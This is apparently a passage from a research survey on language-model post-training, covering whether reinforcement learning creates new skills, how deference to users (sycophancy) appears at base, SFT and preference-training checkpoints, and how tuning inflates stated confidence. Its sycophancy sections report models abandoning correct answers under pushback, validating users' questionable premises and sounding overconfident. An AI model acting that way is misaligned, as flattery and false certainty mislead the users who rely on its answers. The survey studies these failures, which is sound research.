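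Yuan and colleagues also found that practice on separate functions did not teach a model to combine them. This makes their results easier to reconcile with several experiments that seem to contradict them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had practiced two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they could not solve problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills. Similarly, a student who has passed exams in anatomy and pharmacology still needs practice with whole cases.

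*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile. It used reinforcement learning to train models on chains of three to five algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. The models could do every part separately, but they improved only if earlier SFT had included some two-part chains.

Results also depend on the kind of combination. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model produced solutions with structures absent from training, but some lopsided structures remained difficult. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate motion and could merge two such programs, but they solved almost none of the problems that needed a qualitatively different approach.

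### Reinforcement learning in the middle of pretraining

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how much pretraining a model needs before reinforcement learning works. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they trained one copy with SFT, one with reinforcement learning, and one with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

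After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did as well as the usual SFT followed by reinforcement learning, even though it used no worked solutions. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints did not improve at all, and the reported scores exclude them.

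When SFT came first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, much as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. When reinforcement learning started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, both rose. Bansal and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in pass@32 to SFT. They suggest that a model already trained on solutions to the same questions mostly refines those solutions and explores less.

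This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues skipped SFT in their mathematics experiments and still saw narrowing. The pretraining data for their Qwen2.5 models may have included many worked solutions, which could have had a similar effect. The number of attempts also differed. A problem that a model solves once in 200 attempts has a pass@32 of only 15%, so a rise in pass@32 may just mean that rare successes became common. Bansal and colleagues did not go beyond 32 attempts, and their base models might have caught up at 256.

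Their results also show how much reinforcement learning depends on the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning was less effective on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining made its gains much larger, but making the model four times bigger did not. Base models with a higher pass@k generally scored higher after reinforcement learning.

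Reinforcement learning left the small model's scores essentially unchanged on six general tests unrelated to mathematics, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. Learning from its own graded attempts seems to have disturbed the model's other knowledge less than imitating someone else's solutions did.

### When practice has something to reinforce

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the answer depends on the state of the base model, which it describes with two measurements. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how reliably the model can carry out each component skill when told which one to use.

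If both are high, reinforcement learning amplifies solutions the model already finds. If the model has the components but almost never puts them together, the problem is composition. If it lacks some components, it first needs to acquire them, for example through mid-training or SFT.

Qu tested this with two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Three small models learned both operations nearly perfectly. Qu also trained some copies on 100 or 300 examples of mixed sequences. Qu then gave all copies the same reinforcement learning and tested them on 150 new sequences of two to four operations, with 64 attempts at each.

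| Model | Mixed examples | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 before | Pass@64 after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 31.1% | 7.3% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2% | 86.8% | 53.3% | 97.1% |
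| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 97.9% | 63.3% | 99.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 99.8% |

The two Qwen models knew both operations but never produced a complete solution, so the program that checked their answers had nothing to reward. This may also be why the models in *Select and Improve* needed examples of two-part chains.

Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 out of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began, and those few successes were apparently enough for it to learn from. From the test results alone, Gemma looks like an exception, a model that gained the ability from nothing, because it went from no successes in 9,600 attempts to solving almost half of the problems on the first try.

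The case for measuring component skills separately is weaker. Some copies were trained on the first operation in isolation, but on the second only within 300 mixed examples. They almost always failed at the second operation alone, yet reinforcement learning raised their pass@1 on the mixed problems from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. A model can evidently use a skill within a larger problem even if it fails to show that skill in isolation. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support predicts.

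Li and Liu describe similar cases through an analogy with free energy in physics. A high reward corresponds to low energy, and moving away from the base model carries a penalty. Answers that the model gives readily lie in "basins", and answers that it gives rarely lie in "tails". Training that stays close to the base model can make either kind more common. Li and Liu use "capability creation" to mean getting a model past a "barrier", a series of unlikely steps that it can't reliably complete without help such as search or intermediate rewards. Other answers are completely out of the model's reach.

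On this account, most of Yue and colleagues' results concern tails. Yuan and colleagues' results fit the account less well, because their model learned three-function combinations without search or intermediate rewards. Practice on two-function problems seems to have taken the place of both by giving the model an easier step on the way.

### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove that such barriers exist in a simplified setting. Training changes only the model's final layer, and each prompt has a single correct answer. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the base model gives to that answer, and let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate that the developers will accept after training. The number of answers that a checker has to grade is then roughly

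$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ measures how clearly the model's internal features separate correct tokens from wrong ones. If the base model finds the answer once in 200 attempts, $1/\alpha$ is 200 and training is practical. But if the answer has $N$ tokens, each chosen from $V$ possibilities, and the base model does no better than random guessing, then $1/\alpha$ is $V^N$. For an answer of 20 digits, that is $10^{20}$.

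Grading each step removes this exponential growth. The worst case falls from $V^N$ to $N\times V$, which is only 200 in the same example. Similarly, a safe with 20 dials is much easier to open if it clicks as each dial reaches the right digit than if it gives no sign until all 20 are right.

How hard it is to get the average error over all prompts below 5% depends on the probability that the base model gives to the correct answer on its hardest 5% of prompts. If that probability is close to zero, training by rewarding final answers may take exponentially many graded attempts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that no pretraining method can reliably avoid this problem unless it has enough labeled examples to reach a similar error rate on its own.

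In their simulation, the base model gave the correct answer a probability below one in a trillion for 4 of 32 groups of prompts. Rewarding final answers left these groups at zero, while rewarding each correct step improved them. They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. Post-training helped on most of the problems, but both models failed every attempt at the hardest ones. With only 64 attempts per problem, they couldn't tell whether the chance of success was zero or one in a thousand.

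The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't rule out what Yuan and colleagues observed. In a real network, practice on easy problems can change the internal features and make harder problems solvable. The theorem does explain why rewarding the final answer is of little use when a model never gets that answer right.

### Practice against reality

Finished AI systems can do more than repeat their pretraining text, because they have written proofs that no earlier document contained. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how waves focus that had been open since 1991, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

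This doesn't show which stage of training produced the ability. Many steps in a long proof may resemble steps in published mathematics. The model could have learned the steps in pretraining, learned to combine them through reinforcement learning, and found the successful combination by searching through many attempts. To separate these contributions, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools and number of attempts.

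The smaller experiments are enough to reject the strictest version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. A model that goes from almost never combining two skills to doing so routinely, and then does so on longer problems too, has learned more than a format. The results are still consistent with the weaker claim that pretraining supplies most of the ingredients, since nearly every success started from skills the model already had.

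The comparison with a human expert still holds, because experts also keep learning after school. A young doctor who knows the symptoms of pneumonia and how to read an X-ray becomes better at diagnosis by seeing which patients turn out to have it. The results of the X-ray and the laboratory culture don't depend on what the patient hoped to hear. RLVR is similar, because checking a solution with a unit test or against a known answer gives the same result however appealing the solution sounds. It can therefore change what a model is able to do while keeping that ability largely independent of the audience.

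The resemblance has limits. A checker that tests only the final answer also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to produce a correct one. Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment showed that rewarding correct answers can also teach a model to defer to its listener if the listener is usually right.

RLVR's gains are not evidence that approval reshapes knowledge, because approval played no part in these rewards. But reinforcement learning works in much the same way whatever the source of the reward. A model that can recognize what a user believes and argue for almost any position has the skills it needs to flatter users well. If reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine two string functions, rewards for approval might teach it to combine those two skills, without removing anything it knows about antibiotics.

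## Deference to the user measured at each stage of training

A few developers have released copies of their models from every stage of training, so researchers can measure deference to the user at each one. They have found some deference in base models, and often more after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any evaluator has compared the model's own answers. The results depend on whether the user suggests a wrong answer along with the question or objects after the model has replied. If pretraining were independent of any audience and only preference training taught models to seek approval, a base model would not defer to a user who is wrong about antibiotics, and deference would appear only once evaluators started comparing answers.

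### An early conflict over base models

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published tests in which a user gives a short biography, states an opinion and asks a question with two possible answers. For example, a researcher praises research on how language models work inside, then asks whether most of it is on the wrong track. A model that ignored the biographies would side with the user about half the time. Anthropic's large models sided with the user far more often, and models with no RLHF did so about as much as models with a lot of it. Perez and colleagues suggested that this happens because internet text contains many conversations between people with similar views, for example on Reddit.

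The blogger nostalgebraist found this surprising, because nothing in the prompt indicates that this particular assistant agrees with people. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that nostalgebraist ran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Over two rounds of testing, the base models agreed with the user between 48% and 57% of the time. Two tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, agreed 95% and 93% of the time. Reinforcement learning can't explain both scores, because OpenAI used it only on text-davinci-003. An older model, tuned by the same method as text-davinci-002, agreed only 60% of the time.

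Some readers wondered whether Anthropic's model with no RLHF was a pure base model. In earlier work, Anthropic had begun RLHF from a model fine-tuned to respond as if its prompt began with fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. Perez replied that the 2022 study had not used this procedure. The two companies' models may have differed because of their training text or the prompts. A base model continues some documents with agreement and others with an argument, so its behavior depends heavily on the kind of document the prompt resembles.

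### Separating influence from firmness

A model changes its answer only if the user's claim has more influence than the model's initial preference for that answer. Counting changed answers therefore doesn't separate the claim's influence from the strength of that preference.

Yao and colleagues measured the two separately in 13 checkpoints from five model lines: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tulu 3 (which starts from the Llama 3.1 base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. All have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from four test sets, with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Let $a$ be the model's original answer and $x$ the suggested one. If $p_0$ is the model's probability for an answer without the suggestion and $p_s$ its probability with it, then

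$$\text{lead}=\log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)},\qquad \text{push}=\text{lead}-\log\frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(x)}$$

The lead is how firmly the model prefers its own answer to the suggested one, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice, which requires a push at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and a wrong answer 10%. The correct answer's lead, measured as the natural log of the ratio between them, is about 2.1. A user suggests the wrong answer, and the probabilities become 50% and 40%. This reduces the lead by about 1.9, so the model keeps its answer. If the model had started at 50% and 30%, its lead would have been only 0.5, and the same reduction would have changed its answer. If it had started at 98% and 0.5%, the correct answer would still be about 31 times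 as likely as the wrong one after the same reduction.

Post-training multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20. Accuracy rose much less, by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA and only a few points on the other three test sets. Because of the larger leads, the released models flipped less often than their base models when the suggestion came with the question, even though it pushed them at least as hard in most cases. A low flip rate may only mean that a model is hard to sway, which makes it resist correction when it is wrong as well as bad advice when it is right.

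### Claims that come with the question

Yao and colleagues wrote 40 kinds of suggestion, varying who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how strongly they put it. They then ranked the suggestions by how much they shifted each model from the right answer to a wrong one.

Base models already had a ranking of which suggestions swayed them most. A professor's statement swayed them more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", and "I insist the answer is B" swayed them more than "I think the answer might be B". Yao and colleagues checked ten such comparisons in five pairs of base and released models on four test sets. The direction was the same before and after post-training in 196 of the 200 cases. However, they had picked the comparisons that their argument relies on, and the order of suggestions in the middle of the ranking did change.

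However, base models made only small distinctions between sources. Mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", shifted their answers toward it between half as much and as much as a professor's endorsement did. An unreliable stranger's claim had about the same effect as a mention, while a professor's claim or the user's own opinion raised the log-odds by roughly one unit more, which multiplies the odds by a further 2.7. Post-training increased this advantage to between two and four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it about the same in the models built on Llama 3.1.

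*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026), a larger study, reached similar conclusions about firmness. It tested 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, always placing the pressure in the same prompt as the question. The models changed their answers in 55% of trials when an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and in 46% when a random person did. When the user stated the wrong answer as their own belief, the models changed their answers in 17% of trials if the user was very unsure and 47% if the user was very sure. When the user claimed to be a professor but did not endorse an answer, the models changed fewer than 1% of their answers.

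On identical questions, base models flipped 23.3% of the time and their post-trained versions 16.3%, mainly because the post-trained models favored the true answer by a larger margin. De Marez and colleagues found no reliable difference in how far pressure moved base and post-trained models, relative to the normal spread of each model's margins. When each model faced the kind of pressure that worked best on it, the post-trained version did better in 17 of 23 matched pairs. Five of the six exceptions were small models, with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

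So base models do defer to claims that come with the question, contrary to the prediction. This is not evidence that somebody's approval shaped what they learned. Ordinary documents often go on to give an answer that someone has just stated, and probably more often if a professor stated it. Predicting the next token would teach a model to use such clues even if no reader had ever rated the text.

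### Objections after the model has answered

To test the models in conversation, Yao and colleagues let each one answer and then sent a second message as the user. In one version, the message was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", with no reason or alternative answer. They could test only three of the four base models, because the OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter.

Those three abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers at nearly every level of firmness, and almost none of the ones they held most firmly. The main exceptions were the answers that Qwen2.5's base model held loosely and a test set with only two options per question. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model at every level of firmness. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held most loosely, and between 6% and 52% of the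 fifth they held most firmly.

A base model that keeps its answer doesn't necessarily have good judgment. It may be repeating an answer already in the document, and it has had little practice with a chat format in which users raise objections. Still, post-training clearly adds some deference, which doesn't have to come from preference training. In the Tulu 3 line, the checkpoint straight after SFT deferred most, and preference training reduced the deference. In OLMo 2, deference grew at every stage.

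Naming an alternative had a much larger effect. When the user's second message was "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched to the wrong answer on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence placed before the question had changed the answer on only 12% to 52%. OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest answers at each stage of post-training, and the released Mistral and Llama models changed nearly all of theirs. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would keep its firmer answers more often.

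The released Qwen2.5 model, by contrast, gave up nearly all of its least confident answers but only about a quarter of its most confident ones, a smaller share than its base model gave up. Post-training evidently doesn't have to make a model defer to the user regardless of its confidence.

### Three kinds of sycophancy at every checkpoint

Yang and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training, but with longer answers and a wider range of questions. They applied three existing tests to SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tulu 3 8B.

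The rebuttal test uses mathematical and medical questions. After the model answers correctly, the user argues for a specific wrong answer, sometimes claiming expertise or citing an invented study. The score is the share of challenges that make the model switch from right to wrong. The opinion test comes from Perez and colleagues, and a score of 50% is neutral. The social test uses requests for advice, including posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A judge model checks whether each answer validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise. Higher scores mean more sycophancy in all three tests.

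| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttal | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttal | Tulu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tulu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
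| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tulu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine rows, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained checkpoint's. Preference training raised the score in four rows (by an average of 4.2 percentage points), lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy in these models.

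The 92% figure somewhat understates the importance of preference training, because a neutral model would score 50% on the opinion test. Measured from 50%, Tulu 3 had gained 34.8 points by the end of SFT and 42.0 after preference training, so the stages up to and including SFT accounted for 83% of the total gain. Three of the four increases were in Olmo 3, whose scores rose on every test, so the average across models doesn't show the difference between training recipes.

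Olmo 3's largest increase on the opinion test, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came later still, during a stage that Yang and colleagues describe as RLVR. If automatic checks supplied all the rewards, the model became more agreeable without anyone rewarding agreement. Soubki and colleagues found something similar in their arithmetic experiment, where models learned to follow suggestions that were usually right. Yang and colleagues did not test whether Olmo 3 learned to do the same.

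SFT changed the style of advice the most. On Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong, human replies validated the author 6.7% of the time and base models 5% to 10% of the time. Many of the base models' replies were incoherent, and among the coherent ones the rate was 14% to 20%. After SFT, it was 56% to 74%. The base models already accepted users' questionable premises more than 70% of the time.

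On the rebuttal test, all three models were less likely after SFT than their base models to switch to a wrong answer that the user insisted on, but only because of the mathematical questions, where the rate was 27 to 30 percentage points lower. SmolLM3's improvement came from mid-training, which cut its overall rate from 65.9% to 24.5% before SFT raised it again to 53.4%. On medical questions, the rate after SFT was higher than in the base model for SmolLM3 (86% compared with 66%) and Tulu 3 (80% compared with 61%), and about the same for Olmo 3 (87% compared with 84%). A possible reason is that a model can redo a calculation when someone disputes it, but has no comparable way to check from memory whether antibiotics work on colds.

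### Why the studies disagree about base models

Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly hold firm when a user objects, but in Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test, base models gave up correct answers 59% to 78% of the time. The wording of the objections probably explains much of the difference. Every rebuttal in that test gives an alternative answer, and many add an argument or a source. Half of the rebuttals come before the question in a fresh prompt, and Yao and colleagues also found that base models defer in that setup.

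Both studies include the base model Llama 3.1 8B, because Tulu 3 starts from it. In Yao and colleagues' conversations, the base model changed about half of its answers when the user named an alternative, regardless of how firmly it had held them. Yang and colleagues report a similar figure, 59%.

The prompts for base models may also have encouraged them to switch. A base model has no chat format, so Yang and colleagues gave it a plain document containing the question, its first answer and the user's rebuttal, followed by the words "Revised Answer:". In most documents, a revised answer differs from the original. The post-trained models saw the rebuttal as an ordinary chat message, without this cue.

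These differences don't account for everything. Yao and colleagues found that their Mistral base model kept its firmest answers even when the user named an alternative. They also cite an experiment by Genadi and colleagues in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up their answers about half the time when merely challenged. Only three base models have been measured in conversation, too few to conclude that base models in general resist objections.

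The opinion test is a separate case because its questions have no correct answers. The base models in Yang and colleagues' study agreed with users about 72% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for OpenAI's older base models. The newer models may have learned some agreeableness from chatbot text on the web or from instruction data in mid-training. But the figures are not directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues scored written replies and discarded those without a clear position, while nostalgebraist compared the probabilities of the two options.

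### What the training data can and cannot explain

Yang and colleagues scored training text using a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing, and pretraining text scored lowest. Preference data scored the same as SFT data in SmolLM3, higher in Olmo 3 (+0.066 compared with +0.052) and lower in Tulu 3 (+0.001 compared with +0.014). But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets. Models that had been through preference training wrote much of that SFT data, so approval may have influenced it indirectly.

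The scores are a rough guide to sycophancy. Olmo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of grade-school math problems about invented people. One of these problems, about a farmer who weighs his cows to check a news report, contains no flattery. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring text often contains named people and words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the scores may partly reflect a warm, personal tone.

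Average scores also don't show the difference between chosen and rejected answers. Preference training acts on that difference, so two fairly neutral answers can still push a model in a particular direction. In all three model families, the chosen answers scored higher on the agreement pattern than the rejected ones.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a case where such differences mattered a great deal. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that all of them could answer, then challenged each answer in 17 different ways. Eleven challenges named no alternative, such as "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself", and six named a specific wrong answer. The table gives the share of correct answers that each checkpoint abandoned:

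| Checkpoint | No alternative named | Wrong answer named |
|---|---:|---:|
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B released | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B released | 5.3% | 65.7% |

DPO more than doubled how often Olmo 3 gave way when the user named no alternative. When the user named one, the model already gave way almost every time after SFT, so DPO could hardly increase the rate. This may help explain why Yang and colleagues, whose rebuttals always name an alternative, saw only a small effect of preference training on Olmo 3. The Tulu 3 results agree with Yao and colleagues' finding that preference training made Tulu 3 steadier.

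Blank and colleagues traced Olmo 3's increase to the way its developers produced preference pairs. For about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. The large model's answers are usually better, but it also abandoned correct answers 13.6% of the time when challenged, compared with 0.6% for the tiny one. Blank and colleagues then trained new copies on answers from 15 different pairs of models. Let $s_C$ be how often the model that wrote the chosen answers gives way, and $s_R$ how often the model that wrote the rejected answers does. The quantity

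$$\log\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

explained 76% of the variation in how often the new copies gave way. When they swapped the two Qwen models, so that the tiny one wrote the chosen answers, the trained copy gave way only 0.6% of the time, though it also answered fewer questions correctly overall.

The preference pairs did not obviously reward agreement with users. A judge model found that chosen and rejected answers endorsed users' views about equally often. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen answer just 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible didn't reduce the increase in deference, so the signal was apparently spread thinly over the whole dataset. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of the increase.

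This complicates the idea that models learn to defer by seeking approval. In the pairs with the strongest effect, no evaluator compared the two answers, because the preferred one was chosen by the size of the model that wrote it. Shapira and colleagues use a theorem to explain how training amplifies a reward for agreement, but here agreement grew without a visible reward for it. A medical student might similarly become more deferential by imitating how senior doctors differ from beginners, even if no patient or examiner ever praised deference.

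### When deference is sound

A doctor should think again when a professor of pharmacology disagrees, so being influenced by a claim is not always a fault. Goldman's likelihood ratio is one way to judge how much influence is reasonable. Suppose a professor answers four-option questions correctly 90% of the time and spreads any mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. The professor is then 27 times as likely to choose B if B is right than if another particular option is right. By Bayes' rule, hearing the professor choose B should reduce the lead of the model's own answer over B, measured in log-odds, by $\log 27$, or about 3.3.

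The professor's word should reduce the answer's lead by the same amount whether the model held the answer loosely or firmly, provided that the model's probabilities reflect its evidence. A firm answer should survive because its lead is larger. Yao and colleagues found roughly this pattern for claims that came with the question. The reduction varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the lead grew several-fold.

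Base models fail other tests of good judgment. Mentioning an option is not evidence for it, so it should have no effect, but it had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. A suggestion from a stranger who is right only 5% of the time should push a model away from the named option, by about 1.8 on the same assumptions. In Yao and colleagues' tests, no suggestion that named an option pushed a model away from it. Base models seem to be slightly sensitive to expertise but strongly tend to repeat whatever is in the prompt.

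Post-training improves some of this, especially in larger models. In chat format, the released Qwen2.5 models with 14 to 72 billion parameters gave an unreliable stranger's claim about four units less weight than a bare mention, while the 7-billion-parameter model made almost no distinction. Larger models also moved toward trusting the professor more than the user. This shift appeared in base models too, so larger-scale pretraining may teach a model something about whom to trust.

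The user's own opinion is harder to judge. Patients know more than their doctors about some things, such as whether a drug gave them a rash last time, but someone who has to ask which of four answers is right probably isn't a reliable source on the answer. If such users guess correctly 40% of the time, their guess should reduce the model's lead by only about 0.7. In three of the model lines, post-training gave "I think the answer is B" two to four units more weight than a mention, which looks more like deference than sound use of evidence.

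A model should give even less weight to an objection that comes without a reason. Suppose users object to 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. An objection then halves the odds that the answer is right. If the model's confidence was 60%, it should fall to 43%, and the model should reconsider. If it was 99%, it should fall only to 98%, and the model should keep its answer. The released models in Yao and colleagues' study gave way more often when their confidence was low, but most still abandoned too many of their highest-confidence answers.

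Yao and colleagues list three things a model should do when someone disagrees with it: keep a firmly held answer when the objection is unsupported, trust a credible source more than a discredited one, and let its response depend on how sure it was. None of their 13 checkpoints did all three, although each behavior appeared in some of them. They see no evident reason why one training recipe couldn't produce all three.

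## Experiments on approval, accuracy and stated confidence

Training a model on approval could make its answers about antibiotics worse in three ways. It could erase the model's knowledge of pharmacology. It could leave that knowledge intact but distort how the model reports it, for example by turning "probably" into "definitely". Or it could change the model's aim, so that the model gives the accurate answer only when accuracy seems likely to earn a reward. The user might see the same wrong sentence in each case, so researchers have to measure approval and truth separately to tell these effects apart. Many have started by measuring the model's confidence.

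### What calibration measures

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a base model answers 200 medical questions. It assigns a probability of 60% to each of 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and 90% to each of the other 100, of which 90 are right. It is perfectly calibrated on these questions. After post-training, it chooses the same answers but assigns each a probability of 95%. It still gets 150 right, so the test shows no loss of knowledge. But its confidence is now 20 points too high on average, and users can no longer use it to tell which answers are less reliable.

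The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins $B_1,\ldots,B_M$ by confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

In the example, ECE rises from 0 to 0.20. A model can have a low ECE without knowing much. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving each of four options a probability of 25%, although it will be right only a quarter of the time.

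### Calibrated base models and overconfident assistants

Pretraining encourages calibration because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found good calibration even in base models with a billion parameters or fewer. In its comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and the SFT version, both trained with this kind of loss, were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

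A base model can still be confidently wrong about popular misconceptions like those in TruthfulQA, and a good average over thousands of questions can hide this.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) described a model trained with RLHF as very miscalibrated at first sight. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which found that a well-calibrated pretrained model became poorly calibrated after post-training. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's probabilities.

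Newer models show the same pattern. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared base models with their developers' tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
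| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Tuning hardly changed accuracy but greatly increased confidence. The tuned Gemma 3 4B was right 30% of the time, yet its average confidence was about 94%. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, tuning raised the Gemma models' average confidence from around 40% to over 90%. Yao and colleagues saw the same change in the form of firmer answers after post-training.

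### Can the old confidence be recovered?

If tuning has only distorted the model's reports, a simple correction should undo much of the damage. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tried adjusting the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities. At temperature $T$, each probability $p_i$ becomes

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a tuned model gives one answer a probability of 97% and three others 1% each. At a temperature of 2.5, the first answer falls to about 68%, but the ranking stays the same. That same temperature largely fixed the RLHF model's calibration on several tests, which could not have happened if training had scrambled the model's information about which answers were doubtful. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature can repair.

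Changing how researchers ask for a model's confidence also improves calibration. *Just Ask for Calibration* had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2 state their confidence in words or numbers. Combined with a temperature adjustment, this often cut expected calibration error (ECE) by more than half compared with the models' probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2026) presented a model's answer as if the user had written it, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. This improved calibration by up to 26%. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so lost knowledge can't explain the part of the overconfidence that this change removed.

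Other repairs bring back information from the base model. Hu and colleagues averaged the weights of the two versions. In its simplest form, the merged model has weights

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, a merge with $\lambda=0.7$ scored 33.0% on GPQA, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one. Its ECE was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so the accuracy gain could be due to chance, but Hu and colleagues also found that merging beat the tuned versions of the two largest Gemma models by more than 4 points on MMLU-Pro. Merging is weaker evidence of retention than a temperature adjustment, because it partly brings back the old weights and may restore something the tuned model had lost.

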